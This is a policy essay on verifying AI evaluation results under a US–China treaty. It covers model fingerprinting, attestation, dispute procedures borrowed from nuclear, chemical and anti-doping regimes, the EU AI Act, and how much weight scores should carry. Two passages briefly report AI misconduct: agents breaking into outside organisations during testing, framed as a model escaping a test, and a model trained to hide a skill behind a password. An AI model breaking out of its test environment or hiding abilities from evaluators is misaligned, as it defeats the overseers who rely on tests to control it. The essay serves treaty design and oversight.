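Two laboratories can disagree because they tested different models. Inspectors guard against this with chemical samples by sealing each one in a numbered container and recording everyone who handles it. But a model is a file, and a government could hand over a weaker one without leaving any visible mark.

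The simplest safeguard is a fingerprint of the model file, known as a cryptographic hash. This is a short code that a standard formula computes from the file. The same file always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with a matching one. A government could lodge the code with the agency when a developer finishes a model, without revealing the weights. If the file that later reaches the laboratory gives the same code, it is the same file. The technique is decades old and very reliable, but changing a single weight changes the whole code, so a compressed copy with nearly the same abilities would not match. A match also does not show that the testers ran that file, or that the government uses it.

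A laboratory that can reach a model only through a company's service cannot fingerprint the model's file, so it must test the model's behaviour instead. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a tool for this purpose released by Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. Users run set tests through a seller's service and compare the scores with Moonshot's own. This can expose a badly damaged copy, but it is weak proof of identity because different models often score alike. DeepSeek V4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were one point apart on the science test that CAISI used to check its copy. The check was reasonable for CAISI's purpose, which was only to rule out a faulty set-up.

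**Replay** is stronger. If the first laboratory used the fixed order of additions and kept its logs, a second one can load the file with the same fingerprint, enter the same inputs and random settings, and check whether it gets the same text, token for token. Even a single mismatch would need an explanation. The method works today for open models, but it is slower, as already mentioned, and needs matching hardware and software. American and Chinese laboratories would probably use different chips, so they would have to compare the probabilities behind each token and accept small differences. They could set the tolerance using a study like *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which measured this variation on several Nvidia chips and on Huawei's Ascend 910.

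Secure hardware lets an outsider check a test without rerunning it. Some server chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia have a secret key built in at the factory. In a process called attestation, the chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with that key, and anyone can check the signature against the maker's public records. If the test software also computes fingerprints of the weights, the tasks and the answers, the signed record ties one model to one score. Cloud companies already sell basic attestation to customers who don't want the cloud company to see their data.

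It would be much harder to rely on under a treaty, because the owner of the machine may be the one cheating. In October 2025 American researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that stole the keys behind such signatures by connecting less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against somebody who can open the machine. Beijing would also have to trust a key that an American company had installed. Testing at a jointly guarded site would help prevent tampering, but it wouldn't resolve distrust of the manufacturer.

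**Zero-knowledge proofs** show mathematically that a model with a given fingerprint produced a given answer, without revealing the weights or requiring trust in the chip. That is close to what a suspicious rival would want. However, producing the proof takes vastly more computing than running the model, and the demonstrations published by 2025 used models far smaller than the leading ones. On that evidence, proving the result of a hacking test in which an agent takes hundreds of steps is well out of reach.

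Even a perfect proof of this kind covers only the model's side of the test. It wouldn't show that the practice network was working or that the model in the laboratory is the one in use. In the network's third exercise, faults in the network affected up to 40 percent of the failed tasks. Inspectors could check a publicly sold model by buying access anonymously and comparing its answers with those of the laboratory copy. If a government keeps the model to itself, they would need a signed record from the machines that run it, and would first have to know where those machines are.

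## How an accused state can contest a result

A government may accept that the laboratory tested the right model but still dispute the score. To contest it fairly, the government needs notice of the exact charge, access to the evidence, a second test, experts independent of both sides, and a judge other than the accuser. Each step also needs a deadline, because either side may gain from delay. No existing regime provides all of these.

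### Nuclear safeguards

In nuclear safeguards, an accused state is judged by other governments, the 35 member states on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Inspectors report to the agency's director general, who reports to the Board. The Board can find a state in noncompliance and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board must first give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it.

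*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information that IAEA inspectors compare: what the state reports, what inspectors gather on site, and everything else, including news reports and what governments volunteer about each other. An accused state can check the first two against its own records, but it has little chance of answering a rival's intelligence without seeing it.

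The dispute with Iran began in 2019, when IAEA inspectors started asking about man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. The agency's Board passed five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024 calling on Iran to cooperate. A sixth, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), found that Iran's "many failures" to cooperate amounted to noncompliance and that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. The Board adopted it on 12 June 2025 by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025).

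Iran maintained that it had declared everything required. It suggested that saboteurs might have left the particles, said that part of the case relied on documents forged by Israel, and called the vote political. Sabotage is a weak explanation for particles at several sites, especially since the Board accused Iran of "sanitizing" locations. The complaint about politics is stronger, because the four Western governments that proposed the resolution also voted on it. But the Board based the noncompliance finding on Iran's failure to cooperate, which is much easier to show than a secret weapons programme.

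Iran had nowhere to appeal. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement sends most disputes to arbitration, but it excludes a Board finding that the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has not been diverted, which is the finding an accused state would most want to contest. The reason for the exclusion is that arbitration might take years, during which the material could disappear, but it leaves the accused state with only the political process.

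A state can still win an argument earlier, while it is dealing with the inspectors. In January 2023 the agency found particles enriched to 83.7 percent uranium-235 at Fordow, a plant where Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60 percent. Iran said unintended fluctuations had occurred while it was changing the plant's set-up. The agency examined the plant's data, found them consistent with that explanation, and had no further questions, so the Board never had to vote on the matter.

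After the 2025 finding, Iran reportedly announced that it would open another enrichment plant. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States joined in later that month, and inspectors lost access to the enriched uranium. In November, a further resolution prompted Iran to cancel an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). The IAEA complained in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a resolution of 10 June, that it had been unable to verify the material for a year. The Board had still not decided when to send its report to the Security Council.

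The war explains much of this, but an accused state that holds all the evidence can withdraw it in peacetime too. An AI agency would be in a stronger position if it already held the model securely when it announced a score.

### Chemical weapons: ten days to answer, five days to open the door

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party may ask another to explain something suspicious, and the other must reply within 10 days with enough information to resolve the doubt. A party can also send its question through the treaty's 41-member Executive Council, which forwards it within 24 hours. If the party finds the answer inadequate, it can ask for more information, and the Council can have a group of experts examine the data. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the accuser can request a special session of all the parties.

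Most compliance problems never reach a formal dispute. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that the OPCW has handled many shortfalls through informal clarification, technical help and Council decisions that set targets. Most of these cases involved states that had failed to do something the treaty requires, rather than states accused of using chemical weapons.

Serious accusations have strained the procedure. After the Salisbury poisoning in March 2018, Britain gave Russia until the end of the following day to explain itself. Russia replied that the treaty allowed it 10 days, and it asked for samples and a joint investigation. The OPCW's Executive Council rejected the joint investigation by 15 votes to six, with 17 abstentions. Russia's objection to the deadline had merit, but its claim to a joint investigation was weaker, because a suspect who helps run an inquiry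 can obstruct it and the OPCW was already testing its own samples.

In October 2021, 45 states used the 10-day procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied with its own questions. Open Nuclear Network (2024), which studied such cases for lessons about the nuclear test ban, warns that formal requests create "a very public stage" that states can misuse. An AI treaty could keep the first exchange confidential for a fixed time, so that a government with an innocent explanation could offer it without appearing to give in.

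#### The inspection that nobody has requested

Any party to the chemical treaty can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, declared or not. The accused state can't refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote.

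The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach its border and requires it to let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. The inspection may last up to 84 hours. Inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their base, and the accused state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection.

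The accused state has a right and a duty to show that it is complying, and it may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can cover equipment, log off computers, or limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern in another way. The final report records how much access it gave. The Council then considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, may make it pay part of the cost.

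No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 28 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites after a chemical attack at Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. Governments may fear that an inspection that finds nothing will seem to clear the accused state. The procedure is well designed, but nobody knows whether it would work against a state that resisted it.

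Some of the timetable would not carry over to AI. Inspectors watch the vehicles leaving the site while they wait for access, but someone could send a model out over a network. The equivalent precaution would be to record the site's network traffic from the moment the accused state receives notice. An 84-hour visit is also too short for a 30-day test, which a capability limit might need, so inspectors would have to secure a copy of the model during the visit and test it afterwards.

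### Anti-doping: the second bottle

Athletes contest laboratory results far more often than states do, so sport has a more detailed procedure for it. An athlete divides a urine sample between two bottles, A and B, and seals both. If the A sample tests positive, the athlete can ask the laboratory to open and test the B sample, and can attend or send somebody to watch. If the B sample doesn't confirm the result, the charge based on it fails.

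In sports drug testing, laboratories report a violation for some substances only above a decision limit, which is the threshold plus a guard band. The asthma drug salbutamol has a threshold of 1,000 nanograms per millilitre of urine and a decision limit of 1,200.

The Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 3*, part of New Zealand's anti-doping rules, requires the accuser to prove its case to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the hearing panel, a standard between a balance of probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under the worldwide code that national rules follow, panels presume that an accredited laboratory did its work properly. The athlete can rebut this presumption by showing a departure from the rules that could have caused the result, and the accuser must then show that the departure didn't cause it. An international athlete can appeal the first decision to the Court of Arbitration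 for Sport in Switzerland, where three arbitrators hear most cases and each side usually picks one of them.

Testing the second bottle catches handling mistakes but not a wrongly set limit, because the laboratory applies the same limit to both samples. Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian skier, tested positive for growth hormone in early 2011. In March 2013 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared him, although the arbitrators said that many factors suggested he had taken the hormone. They accepted the test but not its decision limits, because the World Anti-Doping Agency had derived them from too few samples, excluded some of the data inconsistently, and not explained its statistics well enough. The agency commissioned new studies, and in 2014 another panel relied on the revised limits to ban a Finnish skier, Juha Lallukka.

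An AI agency that couldn't show how it had set its guard band could lose a dispute in the same way, even if the model was over the limit. It would need to keep the data behind its error rates and give them to any accused state that asked for them.

An accused can also argue that an accurate measurement doesn't show a violation. The cyclist Chris Froome had about 2,000 nanograms of salbutamol per millilitre in a sample from September 2017, far above the decision limit. The rules allow athletes to inhale a limited amount of salbutamol, and his experts argued that a permitted dose could produce widely varying concentrations. The World Anti-Doping Agency accepted that his result was not a violation, and the cycling federation closed the case in July 2018. The case took ten months and extensive expert work that a poorer athlete might not have been able to afford. Small states would have the same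 problem, so a treaty agency should pay for technical advice when an accused state can't.

### The European Union's procedure for AI models

The closest thing to a procedure for contesting an AI evaluation is in EU law, but it applies to companies rather than states. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if a company's documents aren't enough to judge whether it has complied, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU.

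The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for a model's weights, its source code and as much access as the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off logging of the testers' activity, which keeps the test questions secret but leaves the company without its own record of the test.

If the Commission thinks that a company has broken the law, it sends the company preliminary findings. The company gets at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts, whom the company names in advance, may see the rest of the file if they agree not to share it, even with the company. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document from them too, if the harm from disclosing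 it would outweigh its value to the defence.

A finding can lead to a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Court can also review every other decision the European Commission takes under the Act.

A company therefore has notice, a right to reply, some access to the evidence, and recourse to a court. The regulation gives it no right to a second test. It also doesn't settle whether test questions count as the Commission's internal documents, which the right of access excludes. The Commission investigates, makes the findings and decides on the fine, so the first independent judge is the Court. That is tolerable when everyone accepts the Court's authority, but rival governments rarely accept any outside body's authority over them.

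In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, welcomed the draft for its legal certainty.

#### Anthropic and OpenAI

The first cases under these powers concern the summer 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

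On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI were coming. Reuters repeated the report, and the Cyprus News Agency carried it in Greek in *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Neither company has yet received preliminary findings.

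The main dispute so far over AI lab incidents in the EU is whether the AI Act applies to them. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers think this means the Commission has no authority over testing before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes from a test. No evaluation score is in dispute, so these cases may show little about how to contest one. But an accused state would probably also begin by arguing that the treaty doesn't apply to what it did.

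### Evidence that the accused cannot see

An accused government wants to read the test questions because answers to a flawed question are not valid evidence. The agency has reason to refuse, since disclosure could spoil the test or spread dangerous knowledge.

A government can't answer evidence that it hasn't seen. The European Court of Human Rights faced a similar problem in 2009, in a case about foreigners Britain had detained as terrorism suspects. Lawyers with security clearance saw the secret evidence on the detainees' behalf but could not discuss it with them. The Court accepted this arrangement where the detainees knew enough to instruct those lawyers, but found a detention unfair when it rested "solely or to a decisive degree" on secret material that the detainee couldn't effectively challenge.

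**Cleared panels** work in a similar way. A few named experts read everything and give an opinion without repeating what they have read. The EU uses outside experts this way, which is a good solution within one legal system because a court can punish a leak. Between rival states, nobody can punish a government scientist who remembers the questions when she goes home. So the accused state would have to rely on experts from third countries, who might know much less about its model. For questions about pathogens, though, a cleared panel is probably the only acceptable option.

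Sealed test sets let the accused state check more. Before the test, the agency publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole set of tasks, so it can later prove that it didn't change them. If the state contests the score, its experts draw a random sample of tasks and examine them in full. If they draw 40 tasks from a set of 320, they have an 89 percent chance of seeing at least one faulty task when 5 percent of the set is faulty, and a 99 percent chance when 10 percent is. The agency must then retire those 40 tasks, so each dispute uses up an eighth of the set. Replacing hacking tasks is expensive but affordable, but the method doesn't work for tasks too dangerous to show anyone.

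**Filtered disclosure** means releasing everything except the sensitive parts. The accused might get the result of every attempt, the time it took, the error messages and the grader's marks, but not the questions. With these records it could detect a crashed network or a grader that passed blank answers, but not a badly worded question. The agency also decides what to withhold.

The methods can be combined fairly well. The agency could release filtered logs to every accused state, open a sample of the sealed tasks wherever that is safe, and have the cleared panel review the rest. A finding that depended mainly on tasks only the panel had seen would be hard to defend, and the 2009 ruling suggests that a court would agree.

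### Who may run the test

The EU regulation has the most detailed rules on independence. When the Commission chooses outside experts, it considers whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. A company can object to an expert, and the Commission may drop the expert in response if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the criteria.

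These criteria are sensible, but few people may meet them. Outside evaluators often learn to test leading models by working with the companies that build them, because those companies control access. An expert with no recent contract with these companies may be independent but out of practice.

Other funders can also influence an evaluator. A national institute depends on its own government, and a charity may depend on donors who want AI development to stop. Fixed contributions from all the treaty's parties would be better, although the largest contributor could still threaten to stop paying.

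The chemical treaty bars citizens of both the accusing and the accused state from the inspection team. The accuser may propose an observer, and the final report notes any refusal by the accused. In a dispute between the United States and China, the nationality rule would exclude many of the people who know the models best. The remaining experts would come largely from the government testing network, and China, which is outside it, would have reason to doubt their neutrality.

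A mixed team might work better. Each government would name one expert, the two would agree on a third from elsewhere, and all three would watch the same runs and read the same logs. The team would work slowly and might disagree, but a government would find it hard to dismiss a score its own expert had signed.

An accused state should not be able to choose its inspectors. The IAEA's agreements allow a state to reject particular inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced ones. An AI treaty could let each state remove a limited number of names from the list of inspectors once a year, but none after a dispute has begun.

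Accreditation doesn't protect a laboratory from its own government. The Moscow anti-doping laboratory was accredited by the World Anti-Doping Agency while it was covering up positive tests. In December 2014 its director destroyed 1,417 stored samples, although the agency had told him to keep them. Who keeps the sample for retesting matters as much as who tests it, so the accused state should not have sole custody of the sealed copy of a suspect model.

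### One disputed score, day by day

Suppose a treaty sets the limit at 50 percent of tasks. The agency uses the nuclear error rates, which require 320 independent tasks, and declares a violation at 181 passes or more. Its laboratory tests a model that a company sells to the public, and the model passes 186 tasks. When the test began, the agency stored an encrypted copy of the model that it and the government can open only by acting together.

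| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agency tells the government in confidence and hands over the protocol, the filtered logs and the model's fingerprint |
| 3 | The government's outside experts draw 40 of the tasks and examine them at the agency |
| 10 | The government replies that in two of the 40 tasks, a set-up error left the hidden file open to anyone |
| 14 | The agency finds the same error in 14 of the 320 tasks, all of which the model passed, and removes them |
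| 14–44 | A second laboratory tests the sealed copy on 320 new tasks, with the error corrected, for the 30 days that the protocol allows |
| 47 | The second laboratory reports 183 passes |
| 68 | The government's 21 days for comments end |
| 82 | Three panel members, none from either the accusing or the accused state, publish a decision with reasons |

Removing the 14 faulty tasks leaves 172 passes out of 306, two short of the 174 required for a test of that length. The objection was therefore valid, and the government could not have made it without access to the tasks. But adding the second test brings the total to 355 passes out of 626, 12 more than the 343 required, so the panel finds that the model exceeds the limit.

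The treaty has to specify in advance how retest scores count. If the government could ask for four retests and rely on the lowest of the five scores, a model at 60 percent would avoid accusation about 39 percent of the time. If the second score replaced the first, the agency would wrongly accuse a model at the limit only about once in 8,000 cases, but it would miss a 60 percent model 18 percent of the time. Adding the two scores together works better here because it keeps the chance of missing a 60 percent model at about 10 percent and lowers the chance of wrongly accusing a model at the limit to about 0.3 percent.

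#### Before the model is gone

Eighty-two days is short compared with Veerpalu's case, which took more than two years, but the company could still replace the model with a newer version in that time. The government could then argue that there was nothing left to decide. That argument fails because the panel rules on the version that the laboratory tested, which is preserved in the sealed copy. The new version needs its own test, which takes another 30 days.

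The agency could save about two weeks by starting the second test on day 1 instead of waiting for an objection. But the second laboratory might then make the same set-up error when it builds its networks, and the two scores would agree because of that error.

An interim order could keep the model off the market while the panel works. The EU's regulation allows one in urgent cases, on prima facie evidence of a breach and before formal proceedings open. Some of these orders will stop lawful products, about one in three if only 2 percent of parties cheat. The agency could limit the damage by having suspensions end automatically if it misses a deadline, and by compensating the developer if the charge fails.

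No dispute timetable is fast enough to prevent the model from being copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. An interim order can stop public sales, but outsiders cannot tell whether a government is still running a copy elsewhere.

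## What part evaluation results should play in a charge

Even if a score is upheld by a retest and a hearing, it shows only that one model exceeded one limit. Drafters still have to decide how much of a case against a government may rest on that score, and people defend four answers. Testers could make evaluations rigorous enough that a result alone proves a violation. A result could count as one piece of evidence among several. It could justify only an inspection. Or the parties could use evaluations to help revise their limits, and not to judge compliance.

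Most published proposals for verifying AI agreements would have inspectors count chips and training runs first, and give evaluations a smaller role.

### Rules that inspectors can check by counting

Baker and colleagues compare the resources that go into AI by how specialised each is and how much space it takes up. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no space, so they are easy to hide. Electricity for a data centre is hard to hide but has many other uses. High-end AI chips are both specialised and hard to hide, because they have few uses outside AI and a large training run fills buildings with them. Harack and colleagues add that chips are "physical, countable" and come from very few suppliers.

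*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) describes how governments might count chips. They would make the leading chip producers hand over their production and sales records, then compare the total with the chips that known projects declare. They would also use satellite images and electricity data as an extra precaution.

For an accuser, the main advantage of compute records is that the result barely depends on the tester's skill. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, and each chip sustains $5\times10^{14}$ operations a second. If the records show that 2,000 chips worked on one run for 60 days, the run used about $5\times10^{24}$ operations. The accused government can argue that the chips ran slowly or stood idle for a week, but it would have to show that the estimate was about five times too high.

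Counting can also give an earlier warning, because a big training run uses power and chips for weeks before there is a finished model to test. The survey *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes the ideal as detecting cheating before the cheat gains any meaningful advantage.

Baker and colleagues restrict their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, partly because small violations are hard to tell from statistical noise. The 1,000-chip run above is smaller than that, so their methods would not necessarily catch it. Computing records are strong evidence against a state far over the limit, but much weaker evidence against one slightly over a low limit.

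### When less computing power buys more

Governments would limit computing power to limit what AI models can do, but computing power is becoming a less reliable guide to ability. Suppose better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with a third as much computing power each year. After a little over four years, a training run of $10^{22}$ operations would produce a model as capable as one that took $10^{24}$ at signing. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, monitoring begins at $10^{22}$. By then, a run too small for the monitors to notice could produce the abilities that the original ban was meant to prevent.

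Models also improve after their main training run. Daley points to reasoning models, which can gain new abilities by using more computing power when they answer, without a new training run. Harack and colleagues worry about distillation, in which one model generates the training data for another. Nobody knows how far distillation can go, and it would be hard to detect because the second training run could look ordinary.

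Daley calls training compute a "warning indicator, not capability itself", and expects any agreement to change what it monitors. Baker and colleagues think no fixed limit on computing power or capabilities can hold indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

These are good reasons not to rely on one number for a decade, but they are a weak defense for a state accused of exceeding it. A government that allowed a training run five times over the limit broke its promise even if the model turned out to be harmless. The problem is models that stay within the limit but are dangerous anyway, which counting chips can't detect. Somebody has to test the models to find them, so the question of what to do with the results remains.

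### Letting a score prove the violation

Drink-driving law offers a precedent for defining an offence by a measurement. British prosecutors once had to show that alcohol had impaired a person's ability to drive. In 1967 Parliament made it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood, so prosecutors no longer had to prove impairment.

An AI treaty could forbid the release of any model that passes 181 or more of 320 tasks under the agency's protocol. Nobody would then have to argue about what "able to" means. The agency would keep its tasks private, hold a sealed copy of the model and confirm the score in a second laboratory. Tests of this kind have some support on the Chinese side. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong calls for rigorous evaluation of a model's most troubling capabilities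 before release, and for replicable tests run by third parties.

The arithmetic is demanding if the score really has to stand alone. Suppose 2 percent of parties cheat and the treaty requires 95 percent certainty. The evidence then has to multiply the odds of a violation by

$$\frac{95/5}{2/98}\approx 931.$$

A test that catches 90 percent of violations can support a charge on its own only if its false-alarm rate is about 0.1 percent. Adding tasks can reduce random error to that level, but it doesn't correct for leaked answers or a faulty grader. The agency would have to measure how often such faults cause false alarms by testing models it knows to be lawful. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, it would need to test about 3,000 of these models without a false alarm, and nobody has built that many near the frontier.

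A defender of hardened tests can rightly reply that agencies won't test at random. If other evidence has already made a violation as likely as not, the test only has to multiply the odds by 19 to reach a 95 percent probability, and a false-alarm rate just under 5 percent is enough. But in that case the test result doesn't prove the violation by itself.

Improving a test may also do nothing to catch more cheats. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks: whether declared computing work happened as described, whether the declared models have the required properties, whether known data centres did any undeclared work, and whether hidden data centres exist. Evaluations belong to the second. A sensible cheat will target the weakest check. If the agency catches 90 percent of the unlawful models it tests but finds only 30 percent of hidden data centres, the cheat will use a hidden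 data centre and escape 70 percent of the time, even if the test improves to 99 percent.

Hardened scores therefore suit models that companies sell openly and register with the agency, since the register lists the maker and the date. They can't be used for a government's secret model, because it has no score.

### One piece of evidence among several

Harack and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that work well together for checking rules about what a model can do. Inspectors would review the training plan (the data, algorithms and settings). A "proof of training" would show that this plan produced the model. Testers would then evaluate the model to "(attempt to) prove" that it has or lacks an ability.

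They are cautious because a state could train a model to hide a skill until somebody enters a password, and testers might never find it. A review of the algorithm and data might expose the trick. An evaluation, in turn, may reveal a dangerous skill that came from training data the reviewers thought harmless.

Baker and colleagues focus more on running the tests without exposing secrets. Their preferred equipment would take in the developer's model and the inspector's questions and release as little as a pass or a fail. This protects both sides, but it gives an accused government almost nothing to contest. They would let the equipment release more information when a result is ambiguous, and a treaty should require this additional release before anyone relies on a fail in a charge.

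*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the proposal that bears most directly on Washington and Beijing. It comes from the Safe AI Forum, which arranges dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. The paper examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims" and sets out three complementary ways to verify them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. "This model is safe" is too vague to verify, but a claim like "the model with this fingerprint passed 160 of these 320 sealed tasks" could be checked using all three. Inspectors could watch the test, a mathematical proof could tie the answers to the model, and monitored hardware could record the run. Shih and colleagues stress that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

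Choussat and Khoja would rely much more on people. Under their "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and read their messages, code and computing records. Evaluations would measure how much a model improved during post-training, the training that follows the main run, and inspectors could block the release of a model that improved too much. This is a clever use of a test because the same laboratory tests the model before and after, so a bias that lowers both scores equally cancels out. But the plan requires a government to open its best laboratories to a rival. Choussat and Khoja answer that spies can steal trade secrets anyway. That may be true of companies, but it will not persuade many armed forces.

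#### What a second source adds

If a test detects 90 percent of violations and raises false alarms in 5 percent of compliant cases, one alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by 18. That raises a 2 percent probability of a violation to only about 27 percent.

Now suppose power records show a long training run that the developer never declared. Half of violators leave such a record, and so do 5 percent of compliant parties, for innocent reasons. The record therefore multiplies the odds by 10. If the two sources err independently, the factors multiply:

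$$\frac{2}{98}\times18\times10\approx3.7,$$

which is a probability of about 79 percent. Neither source comes close to that on its own.

The calculation goes wrong when the same error can affect both sources. Suppose the developer's old test log, which shows a high score, replaces the power records and is just as informative alone, with the same 50 and 5 percent. If the test answers leaked into the model's training data, the leak raises the score in both the log and the agency's test. Suppose this happens to 2 percent of compliant parties, and both sources wrongly point to a violation each time. Each source still has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, so the agency sees nothing wrong when it examines them separately. But both give false alarms together for at least 2 percent of compliant parties, far more than the 0.25 percent that the multiplication assumes.

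| Compliant parties for which one fault misleads both sources | Combined factor | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 79% |
| 0.5% | 64 | 57% |
| 1% | 39 | 44% |
| 2% | 22 | 31% |

With a 2 percent shared fault, the second source raises the probability only from 27 to 31 percent. If one fault misleads every source for 1 percent of compliant parties, no number of sources can multiply the odds of a violation by more than 100, so an initial probability of 2 percent can never rise above 67 percent.

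Harack and colleagues make the same assumption when they calculate a cheating state's chance of escaping detection. If a state has a 20 percent chance of evading one check and a 5 percent chance of evading another, it has a 1 percent chance of evading both, provided the checks are fully independent. But a state could evade both at once by using a data centre that neither check covers.

Governments have been badly misled by evidence that seemed to come from several sources but came mostly from one. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that several sources had described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons in Iraq. Nearly all of the intelligence on them came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had made his story up. Anyone who bases a charge on several pieces of evidence should have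 to name the single mistake that would do the most damage to all of them and explain how they ruled it out.

Critics also dislike the discretion this approach gives governments. A government can combine many pieces of weak evidence, choose generous factors and announce a high probability. Publishing each source's error rate reduces the problem, but some sources, such as a defector or an intercepted message, have no measured error rate, so the number assigned to them is a judgement.

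### A reason to inspect

The nuclear test ban treaty gives measurements a more modest role. Once it is in force, a party can cite the monitoring network's data when it requests an on-site inspection, which will go ahead if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members approve. The organisation that runs the network supplies data and analysis but leaves the final judgement about an event to the member states.

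Evaluation results are better suited to triggering inspections than to supporting charges. An alarm that is right 27 percent of the time is a poor basis for an accusation but a good reason to look more closely, because a wasted inspection takes some time and money, while a false charge could end the treaty. If a state refuses the inspection, its refusal can also give an accuser firmer grounds than a score. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) points out that failing to submit to safeguards is itself noncompliance under the IAEA's system. An AI treaty could likewise let a high score trigger a duty to admit inspectors.

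However, the same 27 percent means that nearly three in four inspections would be of compliant parties, and each visit might expose secrets. A rival could also use weak results to seek inspections aimed at finding those secrets. The agency can reduce the waste by running a second test with fresh tasks before it asks to enter a building, and by checking chip records before it asks to see code.

Timing is a more serious difficulty, because an evaluation needs a model to test. Daley warns that a system which detects a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Harack and colleagues note that testers can run some assessments on unfinished versions during training. That would help with declared projects, but the first sign of an undeclared one will have to come from chips, power use or an informant.

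### A reason to change the limits

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses test results only to revise its limits, so a mistaken score harms nobody's reputation. At worst, it makes a limit needlessly tight for everyone, and the parties can loosen it later.

Suppose a treaty limits training to $10^{24}$ operations, and testers find that a lawful model trained with $3\times10^{23}$ can do something the parties fear. The limit is then too high. Harack and colleagues suggest capping models somewhat below the smallest size that could pose a significant threat. With a tenfold margin, the new limit would be $3\times10^{22}$. The parties can lower the limit without proving how the model would behave in an enemy's hands or who is to blame for it.

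But the alarming model stays legal unless the treaty has a separate rule for withdrawing it. Revision may also be slow, since the most powerful governments are likely to have the most to lose from a tighter limit. Those governments would still have a reason to want low scores, but their incentive to cheat on the test is weaker than under a capability limit, because one country's low scores can't hide what similar models elsewhere can do.

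The opposite risk is tightening the limit out of fear alone. An evaluation can seldom rule out a hidden ability, and a cautious agency could cite that doubt every year as grounds for a lower limit. Panda's first lesson from nuclear history is that good verification avoids worst-case thinking. A revision clause could allow the limit to fall only when an evaluation has measured an ability, not when it has failed to rule one out.

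This use of evaluations could start before a treaty exists. Panda and McKeon urge technical experts to prepare now, even if political agreement looks unlikely, and propose an exchange among experts on verification. Two countries that had compared how AI ability grows with computing power would at least begin negotiations with a shared estimate of that growth.

### Matching the response to the evidence

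One score can serve several of these purposes in the same agreement because the possible responses need very different amounts of proof. The rule for weighing a false accusation against a missed violation applies to each response separately. A government that asks a question once it thinks a violation is 5 percent likely is treating a needless question as one-nineteenth as harmful as failing to ask a needed one. If it waits for 95 percent before imposing sanctions, it is treating wrongful sanctions as 19 times as bad as wrongly withholding them.

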